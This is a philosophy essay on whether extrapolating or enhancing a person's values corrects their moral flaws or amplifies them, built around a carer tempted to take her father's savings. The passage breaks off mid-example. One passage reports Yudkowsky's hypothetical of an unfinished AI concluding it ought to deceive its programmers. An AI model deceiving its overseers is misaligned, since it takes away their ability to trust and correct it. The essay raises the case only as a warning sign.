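# Does Enhancing or Extrapolating a Person's Values Correct Their Flaws or Amplify Them?

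## What does it mean to extrapolate one person's values?

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what they would want after specified changes, such as learning more, thinking for longer or gaining self-control. Philosophers have used the idea to explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them. In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the right goals, it appears in proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for extrapolating, which is that people are probably confused, biased and self-destructive now, so an AI that acted on their present wishes would be making a mistake. This reason applies well to ignorance, but it is less clear what extrapolation does to a person's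 moral flaws.

Suppose Ruth looks after her elderly father and manages his bank account. She would like to move some of his savings into her own. He would not notice, and her brother, who stands to inherit half, never checks. Her argument for doing it is that she does all the caring and her brother does none. But when she opens the transfer form she feels uneasy, and she usually closes it. What would a wiser Ruth want?

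Whether a wiser Ruth would leave the money alone depends on what "wiser" means. If it includes "more honest", she would, but that follows from the definition and not from the extrapolation. If it means only that she knows more, reasons better and has more self-control, she might stop wanting the money, or she might find a better argument for taking it.

### What changes, and what gives the changes authority

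Everyday extrapolation is harmless. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes someone whose friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The helper brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) leaves open a harder case, whether an AI should help a person smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe that it barely affects their health. In both cases the problem is a single gap in knowledge, and filling it leaves the rest of the person unchanged.

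Ruth has no such gap, because she knows whose money it is. Besides added knowledge, Arbital lists two kinds of change that could affect her values. One is considering more arguments. The other is "reflectivity", which means knowing oneself better and, to some degree, controlling oneself better. In the entry's examples, these changes improve people's values. A person bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A campaigner against green shoes who saw a printout of their own emotions would realize they were motivated by bitterness, not goodwill, and would change their mind.

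But these steps could either correct a flaw or amplify it. Suppose Ruth gets the printout. She may find resentment of her brother behind the argument about caring, and drop the argument. Or she may trace her unease to a strict grandmother and a fear of discovery, and drop the unease instead. More self-control could likewise help her resist the money or keep her hand steady on the transfer form. Arbital concedes, in a parenthesis, that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self get to control which other parts. That question is most of the problem for a person who has both a moral flaw and a check on it.

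Extrapolating a person's values only predicts what they would want under different conditions. One can extrapolate what Ruth would want after a blow to the head, but nobody would take the result as guidance. Idealization is a stronger notion because it covers only the changes that, according to some theory, turn a person's actual attitudes into authoritative ones. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends this step for full-information accounts, on which a person's good is what they would want if fully and vividly informed. The rationale is that desires based on an accurate picture of an option deserve more weight. A woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, has a poor idea of the marriage she would actually get. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream has them cleanse their palate between flavors for the same reason, so that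 they judge each flavor accurately.

This is a decent reason to trust an informed Ruth about what would be good for her, but not obviously a reason to trust her about her father. She could learn in perfect detail what life with his savings would be like and find that she would enjoy it.

A flaw here is a standing disposition to do or want what is wrong by some stated standard, such as Ruth's readiness to treat her father's money as her own. A single lapse is not a flaw. A hesitation is a doubt, aversion or reluctance that delays or stops an act the person otherwise has reason or desire to do. Hesitations are not always good. Ruth may hesitate over the transfer, but also over calling a doctor when her father badly needs one. A hesitation is a safeguard only if she acts better with it than she would without it. That depends on what the hesitation stops, which nobody can tell from the feeling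 alone.

Some of the changes imagined in an extrapolation are ones that writers on human enhancement discuss as real interventions. Cognitive enhancement is an increase in knowledge, reasoning, memory or speed of thought. Moral enhancement is a change meant to make a person's motives, judgment or conduct morally better. Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008) defines the term more narrowly, by motives alone. On this definition, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to leave her with better future motives, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had. A change that strengthens one good motive can therefore fail the test by weakening another.

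Douglas proposes starting with what he calls counter-moral emotions, which are bad motives in themselves or interfere with good ones. His examples are aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. His method is to weaken the emotion, which would do damage if the emotion were Ruth's unease. Douglas acknowledges that even aggression may be the right motive when one person attacks another on the street, and that more sympathy would not improve someone whom sympathy already overwhelms.

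The line between cognitive and moral enhancement is not sharp either. *Moral enhancement*, an encyclopedia entry by Forsberg and Douglas, describes a proposal by Schaefer and Savulescu to improve people morally by improving the processes behind their judgments, including logical competence, conceptual understanding, openness and empathy. Much of that list is cognitive enhancement, and it counts as moral enhancement only if better reasoning tends to produce better conduct.

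### What can happen to the flaw

A cognitive enhancement may correct Ruth's flaw, preserve it, or amplify it. It is corrected if, for example, she works out what her father's care will cost over ten years, sees that he will need all of the money, and stops wanting it. It is preserved if she becomes quicker and better informed about everything else but remains as tempted and as uneasy as before. It is amplified if it does more harm. This can happen even if she wants the money no more than before, because there are fewer obstacles to acting on the flaw or because each act has a larger effect.

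Three changes could bring that about. Ruth may find better justifications, so that an argument she used to half-believe becomes one she could defend to her brother, with figures for the market price of home care. Her inhibition may weaken, so that the argument is as poor as ever but she no longer feels uneasy, or her unease no longer stops her. Or she may gain power by learning how the bank flags unusual transfers and how to stay under the threshold, so that she can move in one evening what used to take three. Persson and Savulescu, as Forsberg and Douglas report, raise the worry about power on a large scale. They hold that human moral psychology developed in small, close-knit societies with primitive tools, and that people with much the same psychology can now affect the whole world and the far future.

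One of these changes can also cause another. If Ruth was uneasy partly because she sensed that her argument was bad, a better argument will also reduce her unease.

An enhancement that improves a person's reasoning could still leave other people worse off, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that over a few years Ruth talks herself into a transfer 20 times but balks 15 times, so she makes 5 transfers, each doing 1 unit of harm. Total harm is the number of times she talks herself into a transfer, multiplied by the share of those times she goes through with it, multiplied by the harm per transfer: 20 × 0.25 × 1 = 5. Now suppose an enhancement halves the number of times she talks herself into a transfer, and then the other two quantities change in turn.

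| Situation | Times she talks herself into it | Share on which she balks | Wrong acts (average) | Harm per act | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 20 | 75% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Half the rationalizations | 10 | 75% | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Each act also three times as effective | 10 | 75% | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Balking also falls to 20% | 10 | 20% | 8 | 3 | 24 |

In the last row, Ruth fools herself half as often as she used to but does nearly five times the harm. Her better reasoning, on its own, would halve the harm, but she also carries out 3.2 times as large a share of her rationalized plans, and each one does 3 times the damage.

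The enhancement halves the number of Ruth's rationalizations, so if each wrong act does the same harm as before, her father is better off as long as she still balks more than half the time. If each act is three times as effective, she has to balk five times out of six just to keep the total harm at 5, so her hesitation must become more reliable than it was before. The same drop in hesitation matters most for people who used to balk most often. Someone who goes from balking 95% of the time to 80% commits four times as many wrong acts, while someone who goes from 20% to 5% commits only about a fifth more.

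The table assumes that better reasoning leads to fewer rationalizations. If it led to more, say 30, harm would rise to 7.5 if nothing else changed. But an enhanced Ruth with 10 rationalizations, triple the power and a balking rate of 90% would do 3 units of harm, less than she did at the start. How these quantities change in real people is an empirical question.

### By what standard is it a flaw?

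Ruth's plan is easy to call wrong because nearly everyone would agree that it is. In general, though, calling a disposition a flaw requires a standard, which might be the person's own ideals, the claims of other people, or moral truth, if there is any. The same unease can be a flaw by one of these standards and not by another.

An extrapolation could start with Ruth's own ideals. People have desires that they wish they did not have; Alignment Forum's *Value Extrapolation*, a short wiki entry, gives the mild example of wishing not to want so much cake. If Ruth wishes she were a daughter who never had such thoughts, the temptation is a flaw by her own standards, and extrapolating toward the person she wants to be would remove it. But if she instead admired people who take what they think they have earned, and despised herself for hesitating, the same extrapolation would remove her hesitation.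 Her father would then lose money even though the procedure had worked as designed.

If the standard is other people's claims, it doesn't matter what Ruth admires. The money is her father's, he needs it, and he has not agreed to her taking it. An observer can check the harm to him without first working out what an ideal Ruth would think. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls for aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", also appeals to a standard other than what people want. It objects that CEV still tests correctness by what people would want, however idealized, and it proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even an extrapolated wish may not override. If idealized humanity favored some benevolent deception, an AI that kept to the floor would still not deceive. But the paper justifies the floor by arguing that almost any set of goals needs these things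 to succeed. That justification looks weak in Ruth's case, because quietly stealing from her inattentive old father may serve her goals very well and would still wrong him.

Other people's claims can also conflict with moral truth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a person buying a birthday present for their partner. This person strongly suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests any special weight and would spend the money differently. Suppose they balk at their reflective self's advice and buy the present. Balking is a safeguard if partners have special claims on each other, but it keeps them doing something slightly wrong if the true morality is strictly impartial.

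Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is a true morality. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines moral realism as the view that there are objective moral facts. For a realist, Ruth's reflection is like an instrument that can be inaccurate. Sobel reports the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch, where it makes sense to charge the battery because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. A realist can therefore hold that a well-informed, coherent and untroubled Ruth who approves of the theft is mistaken, and that her old unease had some basis.

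Anti-realists think there are no such mind-independent facts. On one common version of the view, what is valuable relative to Ruth is whatever an idealized Ruth would value, so if the idealized Ruth endorses the theft, she has missed nothing. The stock example among philosophers is an ideally coherent Caligula, who on such a view has reason to torture people for fun. Anti-realists can still condemn Caligula and Ruth, by their own values or on behalf of the victims, but they cannot easily say that either has overlooked a fact.

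Arbital tries to keep some of the realist's firmness without any irreducible moral properties. Its test case is a pill that makes the taker think it right to murder twelve-year-olds. The entry argues that taking the pill would not make murder right, because "right" refers to what follows from the mind the person has now, not the mind the pill would produce. This answer helps less with Ruth, because her wish for the money and her unease are both already part of the mind one starts from. An enhancement that removed the unease might be a legitimate step in the extrapolation, or it might be no different from the pill. The entry tells the two apart using the conditions that people would themselves endorse for separating valid arguments from arguments that merely change minds, so the distinction again depends on the person's own ideals.

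Realists and anti-realists may also expect different things of reflection. Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien, so they might believe it without acting on it, or prefer not to learn it. If realism is false, the gap between morality and what people want anyway is smaller, but there is little reason to think that people who start with different values will end up with the same ones. So a realist might worry that Ruth would see that the theft is wrong and not care, while an anti-realist might worry that reflection would never turn her against it. Neither prediction strictly follows from realism or anti-realism. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that an anti-realist Kantian and a realist could both expect all humans to converge on the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, and disagree only about whether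 those ideals are the truth. They could likewise agree about how many transfers an enhanced Ruth would make and how much her father would lose.

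## How can a hesitation guard against wrongdoing?

When Ruth closes the transfer form, her father keeps his money, whatever her reason for closing it. Her unease was useful that evening, but that doesn't show that a wiser Ruth should still feel it. Drug and brain-lesion studies can test what people do when such feelings weaken. The philosophical case for hesitation is much older, and it begins by comparing wrongdoers who are troubled by what they do with those who aren't.

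### Cool vice

Book 7 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* compares the akratic person, who acts against their own judgment of what is best, with the vicious person. The akratic person overindulges, thinks it was a mistake, and regrets it. The vicious person overindulges by choice, stands by the choice, and does not regret it. Aristotle concludes that akrasia is curable and vice is not. He writes that vice is "unconscious of itself" and likens it to a continuous disease such as consumption, while he likens akrasia to epilepsy, which comes and goes.

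The akratic person already has the right judgment, so more self-control would cure them. The same gift would make a vicious person better at vice. (Aristotle is less tidy in Book IX, where he describes bad people as torn and full of regret. One way to square the passages is to suppose that he had both curable and incurable vice in mind.)

Ruth fits neither description very well. On some evenings she has persuaded herself that the money is her due, but she closes the form anyway. On those evenings she acts well by going against her own judgment. Aristotle takes a similar example from Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to trick a wounded man out of his bow, which the Greeks need in order to take Troy. Neoptolemus begins the deceit but cannot go through with it, because lying pains him. Aristotle thinks he deserves praise, so a readiness to stand by every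 decision cannot be a virtue.

If it can be good to abandon a decision, as Neoptolemus did, then a weak-willed fool might be virtuous, since he would judge good acts to be bad and then do them anyway. Aristotle replies that Neoptolemus was not weak-willed, because he gave up his resolution for the noble pleasure of telling the truth. That seems right about Neoptolemus, who was honest before Odysseus influenced him. It is harder to apply to someone who has had both the plan and the qualms for years.

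Near the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant lists moderation of the passions, self-control and calm deliberation as qualities that help a good will do its work. Without a good will, he says, they can become extremely bad, and coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous. These are close to the qualities that extrapolation is supposed to add. Kant does not explain why the cool scoundrel is worse, but two reasons are plausible. A calm thief plans better than a nervous one and is less likely to give up halfway. Only the second reason involves losing a hesitation. Ruth would also be more dangerous to her father if she stayed just as uneasy but stopped making clerical errors.

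### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, asks what sympathy does in people whose principles are bad. He uses "sympathy" for any fellow-feeling, including a reluctance to do something that will hurt someone. He does not think sympathy is always right. For example, it might be wrong for a mother to give in to it when her sick child clings to her and screams as she tries to hand the child to the doctor.

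In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. Huck learned his morality in rural Missouri, where people treat slaves as property, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tells them the man is white.

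Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck believes that he owes it to Miss Watson, that Jim is her property, and that he was wrong not to report the escape. He has only his sympathy for Jim as a motive to protect him, and he blames his failure to turn Jim in on weakness. Giving Huck more willpower and changing nothing else would have sent Jim back to slavery.

Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, had hesitations as well. In a speech to SS generals he spoke of what it means to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand, and praised his men for sticking it out while remaining "decent fellows". He wanted them to keep their sympathies and act against them. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a lifelong inner division, and Bennett agrees. None of this helped the victims. Himmler even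 found a use for the feeling, since the harder the killing was to bear, the more glorious it seemed to him to have done it. A wrongdoer's reluctance is therefore a safeguard only if it stops some of the wrong he would otherwise do.

Bennett's third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian. Edwards harmed nobody in the way Himmler did, but Bennett calls his morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards argued that sinners deserve eternal torment because a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He seems to have felt no pity that might have made him doubt this argument. He also predicted that the saints in heaven would watch the damned suffer and rejoice, without pitying them, because they would know that God doesn't pity them either.

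Edwards's saints are uncomfortably like the product of an extrapolation. They know more than living people do, they are at peace with themselves, and they have lost the feeling that might have helped them notice something was wrong with the principle. They aren't evidence about real reflection, since Edwards gave them his own opinions, but anyone who imagines an idealized person risks doing the same.

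Bennett advises people to keep their principles and check them against their sympathies. Huck instead decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest, which will work out because he is kind. But most people have spells of meanness or depression, when principles can carry them through. Bennett's model is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Still, Bennett doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier shaken by some ghastly incident would have been right not to let it make him a pacifist.

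The trouble with this advice is that, as Bennett admits, nobody can pick out their own bad principles. If they could, they would already have dropped them. Huck in the canoe and the shaken soldier both feel sick about doing what they believe is right, and neither can tell from that feeling whether his principle is a bad one.

### Was Huck just lucky?

One could object that Huck did the right thing by accident, since a soft-hearted boy might have lied just as readily to protect a murderer. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), accepts that some people who act well deserve no credit for it, such as Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a good reputation is profitable. She considers his fairness accidental because his reason for it has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. In her view, it would be accidental even if the profit motive always led to right action.

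Wanting to do right does not solve the problem either. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he believes that only the killing of Jews is wrong. Ron acts rightly because he wants to act rightly, but his reason is still wrong.

On Arpaly's reading, Huck is the reverse of Ron. While he and Jim talk on the raft, he keeps noticing, without thinking it over, that Jim is a person much like himself. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologizing to Jim. His reluctance to report Jim comes largely from what he notices, so he is responding to what makes it wrong to hand Jim over, though he would deny it. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's best judgment. She would give Huck no credit if he had merely felt the tenderness people feel for animals with big eyes.

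Arpaly also thinks that acting against one's best judgment can be more rational than following it. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post, quotes her book *Unprincipled Virtue* on people whose best judgment is so irrational that following it would be the larger mistake. One of her examples is Emily, who is convinced she should get a doctorate in chemistry but becomes restless and miserable in the program. Her misery is a response to real signs that the work does not suit her, and she quits before she has put any of them into words.

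Sliwa (2016) disagrees, arguing that a right act has moral worth only if the person knows that it is right, which Huck does not. For the protection of other people, though, the more important doubt is about what Huck would do next time. In lecture notes on Arpaly's paper, MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) distinguishes two things that might be "no accident", that Huck's motive produced a right act and that Huck, of all people, did the right thing. Arpaly's point about right reasons deals with the motive, but Jim's safety also depends on whether Huck can be relied on to do the right thing.

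Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from it, and that the final part shows this most clearly. There Jim is a captive again, and Tom Sawyer insists on a long, theatrical rescue that leaves Jim locked in a hut with rats and snakes. Huck thinks the plan is silly, but whatever held him back in the canoe does not stop him from going along with it.

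Moral credit and reliability are separate. Arpaly's later *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* states that moral worth does not come from statistical reliability. A merely squeamish boy might deserve no praise and still protect more runaways than Huck.

A thought experiment in the same paper bears on how well hesitations hold up against clever arguments. Diana and Deirdre both behave well. Diana cares about doing whatever morality requires, while Deirdre cares directly about the things that make acts right, such as other people's wellbeing. Then a brilliant teacher, or a nefarious neuroscientist, convinces both that morality requires an act they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre says something like "screw morality" and keeps refusing.

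If enhancement gives people better arguments for bad acts, we should hope they hesitate as Deirdre does, because they can hesitate this way even when they can't rebut the argument. But the same hesitation would also make them resist good arguments: if Deirdre felt this way about interracial marriage, it would be just as hard to persuade her that it was acceptable.

### Does a divided mind need mending?

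Huck, Himmler and Ruth are all divided, and making a person more coherent would presumably end the division. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who did most to make wholeheartedness an ideal, would have counted that as a gain. In his view, people have desires and also want to act on some of them and not on others. A wholehearted person may still feel a desire they reject, but they have no doubt that they reject it. An ambivalent person both wants and doesn't want to act on the same desire, so there is no settled answer to what they want, and whatever they do goes against part of their own will.

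Frankfurt's ideal is to be wholehearted, but he wrote in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that a wholehearted person could be thoroughly wicked. Ruth could become wholehearted by rejecting her wish for the money, or by deciding that her unease is left over from childhood and not really part of her. Either would end her ambivalence, and Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to prefer the first, which would leave her father with his savings.

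David Velleman objects in *Identification and Identity* (2002) that taking sides against part of oneself can make a person ill. His example is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the Rat Man became sick because he disowned his hatred and treated it as foreign, which is much what Frankfurt recommends. Velleman thinks the Rat Man would have done better to admit both feelings and let each temper the other. The longing to be wholehearted may itself be a defense against unwanted feelings.

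If Velleman is right, an enhancement that made Ruth coherent by classing her unease as foreign would have left the unease unresolved and stopped her from listening to it.

Justin Coates goes further in *A Wholehearted Defense of Ambivalence* (2017), arguing that ambivalence can be part of functioning well as an agent. Sometimes there are good reasons on both sides, and a person who responds to all of them will be torn. Bennett's mother with the screaming child, for example, should hand the child over and should hate doing it. If she felt no conflict, she would be missing something. For Coates, then, removing such a person's conflict would make them respond less accurately to the reasons on both sides.

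Some of Ruth's conflict is like that, because she does all the caring and her brother takes advantage of it. A more coherent Ruth might keep the grievance and give up the theft, for instance by asking her brother to pay for help. The defenders of ambivalence have shown that its absence is not always an improvement, but they have not shown that it protects anyone, since Himmler was about as divided as a person can be.

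### Protection from one's own cleverness

Yudkowsky's CEV proposal relies on people thinking better, but he has also written one of the stronger defenses of not trusting one's own thinking. In a series of blog posts from October 2008, he starts from the feeling that stops people from stealing even when they think no one is looking. He tentatively suggests that this feeling evolved because people tend to underestimate their chances of getting caught. On this account, ancestors who stole whenever they expected to get away with it were wrong often enough that stealing did them more harm than good, so a feeling that held them back regardless was an advantage. A reader asked why people had not instead evolved to give a higher estimate of getting caught. Yudkowsky answered that mutations may produce a feeling more easily than a piece of knowledge, as with the fear of snakes.

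On this account, the inhibition evolved to protect the thief, so it protects victims only where the group would have punished the theft. Yudkowsky accepts that moral codes vary, and that members of some tribes might kill a stranger without hesitating. The inhibition would protect Ruth's father, but it might not protect a foreigner she defrauded online.

*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, from the same series, adds a reason unrelated to getting caught. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution built people to sincerely believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. If so, the fact that seizing power seems right is weak evidence that it is right. His remedy is a rule that sounds like nonsense at first: for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to gain power, even when the tribe would benefit.

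Refusing to break a rule can make sense even when breaking it looks justified. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone has 1,000 chances to break a serious rule, and breaking it would be best on 10 of them. They recognize 9 of the 10. On the other 990, self-serving reasoning makes a breach look justified 5% of the time, or about 50 times. A breach therefore looks justified about 59 times, but it is justified in only 9 of those cases, or roughly 15%. This person should never break the rule, however good the case looks, unless a justified breach does at least 5.5 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

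If an enhancement makes them think more clearly and the 5% falls to 0.5%, nearly two out of three apparent justifications are sound, and always refusing may do more harm than good. If they instead use the extra intelligence to make excuses and the 5% rises to 10%, only about one in twelve is sound, and they need the rule more than before, even though they would feel just as justified as in the first case.

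Yudkowsky uses "ethical injunction" to mean a rule that a person keeps even when breaking it seems right. The idea came partly from thinking about AI. If a half-finished AI concludes that it ought to deceive its programmers, something has probably gone wrong with its goals, so it should shut itself down without reconsidering. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know about self-serving bias may not be able to allow for it and decide case by case, because their reasoning about their bias may be biased too. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for less strictness, though a more complicated world might just as well call for more.

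Yudkowsky doesn't claim that injunctions are never wrong. One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. He pairs it with the story of Knut Haukelid, a Norwegian saboteur in the Second World War, who slipped aboard a ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic program. The watchman found the saboteurs and agreed to overlook them. Haukelid thought of warning him, but decided that it might endanger the mission, and thanked him instead. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky says Germany probably would not have got the bomb anyway, but he cannot bring himself to condemn Haukelid.

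The argument also depends on which way a mind is biased. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate the harm their own self-interested acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Some people have a milder form of this bias. When an exhausted carer thinks it selfish to take a day off, her hesitation guards against a selfishness she doesn't have.

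### When the hesitation is on the wrong side

Someone has to decide which injunctions to include, and one early reader of Yudkowsky's posts asked who that would be. The people in charge of social training might well want to include "never question our noble leader". Huck's upbringing had taught him "never help a slave escape". His guilt about Miss Watson was also a hesitation, but it safeguarded slavery and nearly stopped him from protecting Jim. Twain later described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart and a deformed conscience", but Huck experienced both only as feeling bad.

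*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) makes the best-known case for trusting such feelings. It discusses human cloning, which most people at the time found repellent without being able to say why. Kass grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept things that once revolted them, but he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an adequate argument for their horror at father-daughter incest, bestiality, mutilating a corpse, cannibalism, rape or murder, and says that nobody thinks the horror suspect if they can't. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

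Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, replies that the examples do not support him. Rape and murder harm people who have not consented, and so does incest with a minor. Sex with animals usually hurts the animals. We can easily say what is wrong with these acts, and disgust adds nothing. Only for mutilating a corpse, and perhaps for eating someone who died naturally, is it hard to explain the wrong in terms of harm, and Nussbaum thinks that case calls for reflection.

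She then challenges Kass by pointing out that people have also felt disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples and disabled people in public. If he calls that disgust wise, his view is monstrous. Otherwise, he needs a way to tell wise disgust from unwise disgust, and he offers none. Disgust is also missing from many cases where it would be useful. For example, people often admire greed and sharp business practice, though both do a lot of damage.

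Nussbaum argues that disgust responds to an idea of contamination and persists when the danger has gone. She draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, whose subjects sniffed the same odor from two vials, believing that one held cheese and the other feces. They usually liked the "cheese" and found the "feces" repellent. People also refuse to eat a sterilized cockroach, though they will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone. Disgust is therefore a poor detector of harm and is easy to direct at a despised group.

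Nussbaum does not distrust emotions in general. She thinks indignation responds to wrongful harm and rests on reasons people can share. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with *Reason* magazine, she says that if someone murdered her child, she could give others reasons to share her anger, whereas a man who finds gay men disgusting has no comparable reasons to offer.

Nussbaum's appeal to shareable reasons works well against Kass, but it is awkward for Huck. His guilt had reasons behind it that every white adult he knew would have accepted, while his sympathy had none that he could state. Nussbaum could answer that reasons are not public if they leave out Jim, and that Jim would not have accepted these. That seems correct, but her test then depends on whose reasons count, which Huck's society had got wrong.

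Kass and Nussbaum are also arguing about law. Kass wants to ban cloning, and a feeling must be very reliable to justify a ban. It can be much less reliable and still justify waiting a week. Some of the repugnance may have been mere attachment to the way things are, which people can test for, but even a fairly unreliable feeling is worth investigating if that takes little effort. Kass himself investigates the repugnance and offers arguments about a clone's identity and about treating children as manufactured goods. People can assess those arguments whether or not they share the repugnance.

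### What the hesitation is doing

How much a person loses when a hesitation goes away depends on what it did for them. Sometimes it carries information, as when Emily's misery reflected something about chemistry that she had not yet worked out, and Huck's nausea reflected something about Jim. Better reasoning could replace a feeling like that. If Huck had come to believe that nobody can own a person, he could have protected Jim without feeling sick. The person loses that information if the feeling goes away before they understand what it was about, as when Ruth traces her unease to a strict grandmother and looks no further.

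A hesitation can also give circumstances or feelings time to change, which is easy to overlook in someone who thinks fast. If Ruth thought faster, she could do a week's deliberation in an evening. But during a real week her father might fall ill and need the money, or her resentment might cool after a good night's sleep, and thinking faster would not make either happen sooner.

A hesitation blocks an act best when the person cannot argue it away. Yudkowsky wants this from an injunction, but it conflicts with what one wants from a source of information. If Ruth's unease is evidence, it should fade when she finds a sound reply to it, but if it is a barrier against her own excuses, it should stay however good the reply sounds. One feeling can't serve both purposes perfectly, so an enhancer who strengthened or weakened it would serve one at the expense of the other.

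Finally, a hesitation may lead a person to consult someone else, which helps only if the other person does not share the same mistake. Any respectable adult Huck asked along the river would have told him to turn Jim in. Ruth is better placed, because she could call her brother. He is lazy and wants his half of the inheritance, but he has a strong reason to look for the flaw in her argument.

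## Would full information make a person's values better?

Ruth's brother could tell her things about their father's money that she doesn't know or would rather not picture. Full-information accounts go much further and appeal to what Ruth would want if she were fully and vividly informed. They use this to determine what is good for her and, in some versions, what she has reason to do. These accounts handle ordinary mistakes well, but it is less clear that they can deal with moral flaws. Moral flaws here are judged by other people's claims, so a corrupt official or a cruel emperor wrongs his victims whatever he would think on reflection.

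### From impartial observer to informed adviser

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly at once, has no stake in the matter and no special attachment to anyone, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer is not based on any particular person and would have little in common with Ruth, since it would not be her father's daughter and would have no use for his money. It would probably condemn the transfer, but largely because Firth defined it as impartial, and Ruth could learn every fact without becoming impartial.

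In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests a person's own desires without requiring the person to be impartial. He calls the test "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A fact is relevant if the science and evidence of the day support it and thinking about it would change the desire. Nobody may praise or scold the person, or offer rewards. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Suppose a man has feared all dogs since one bit him when he was four. If he keeps picturing what most dogs are like and how rarely they bite, his fear may shrink to match the actual risk.

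Brandt's test changes only the information a person has in mind. It puts no limit on what they may end up wanting, so a cruel desire that survives the test counts as no less rational than a kind one. Brandt argued that benevolence would usually survive, but that is a prediction about human psychology and not part of the test.

Adrian Piper criticizes the procedure in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. On Piper's reading, it works on childhood associations by training people to notice differences and become more aware of their reactions. Piper considers this conditioning rather than deliberation, so at best it separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Brandt tried to keep the test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. Piper replies that what "would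 actually" happen is still hypothetical.

Piper's complaint about conditioning applies to Ruth's unease. If a strict grandmother instilled the unease, Ruth might lose it after a few weeks of picturing her father, comfortable and unaware that anything is missing, much as the man loses his fear of dogs. By Brandt's test, the unease would then have been irrational. But repeated exposure can also weaken a feeling that wasn't a mistake, as when people who are wrong to shed blood get used to the sight of it.

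Railton's account in *Moral Realism* (1986), as Zhuang (2025) summarizes it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of them would want the ordinary version to desire it. The informed version's own desires would be a poor guide, because someone who knows everything would not want a map, even if the ordinary version is lost and needs one. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a blog post, retells the standard example, in which Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist, can drink milk or water. Milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes about it, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water. The actual Lonnie could also learn that water is better for him by noticing which drinks help.

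Railton improves the adviser's knowledge and reasoning but does not change the person who gets the advice. Railton does not stipulate that either of them is decent.

### The honest official

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), describes an honest official who could take bribes. If he dwelt vividly on what the money would buy, he might start taking it. It would be odd to conclude that his honesty had been irrational.

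Suppose a builder offers a town official $20,000 to approve a cheap storm drain. The official would love a boat, and the money would buy one. The drain will fail within a few years, and repairs will cost the town's 50,000 residents $2 each in taxes. He has refused such offers for years, partly by not letting himself think about boats.

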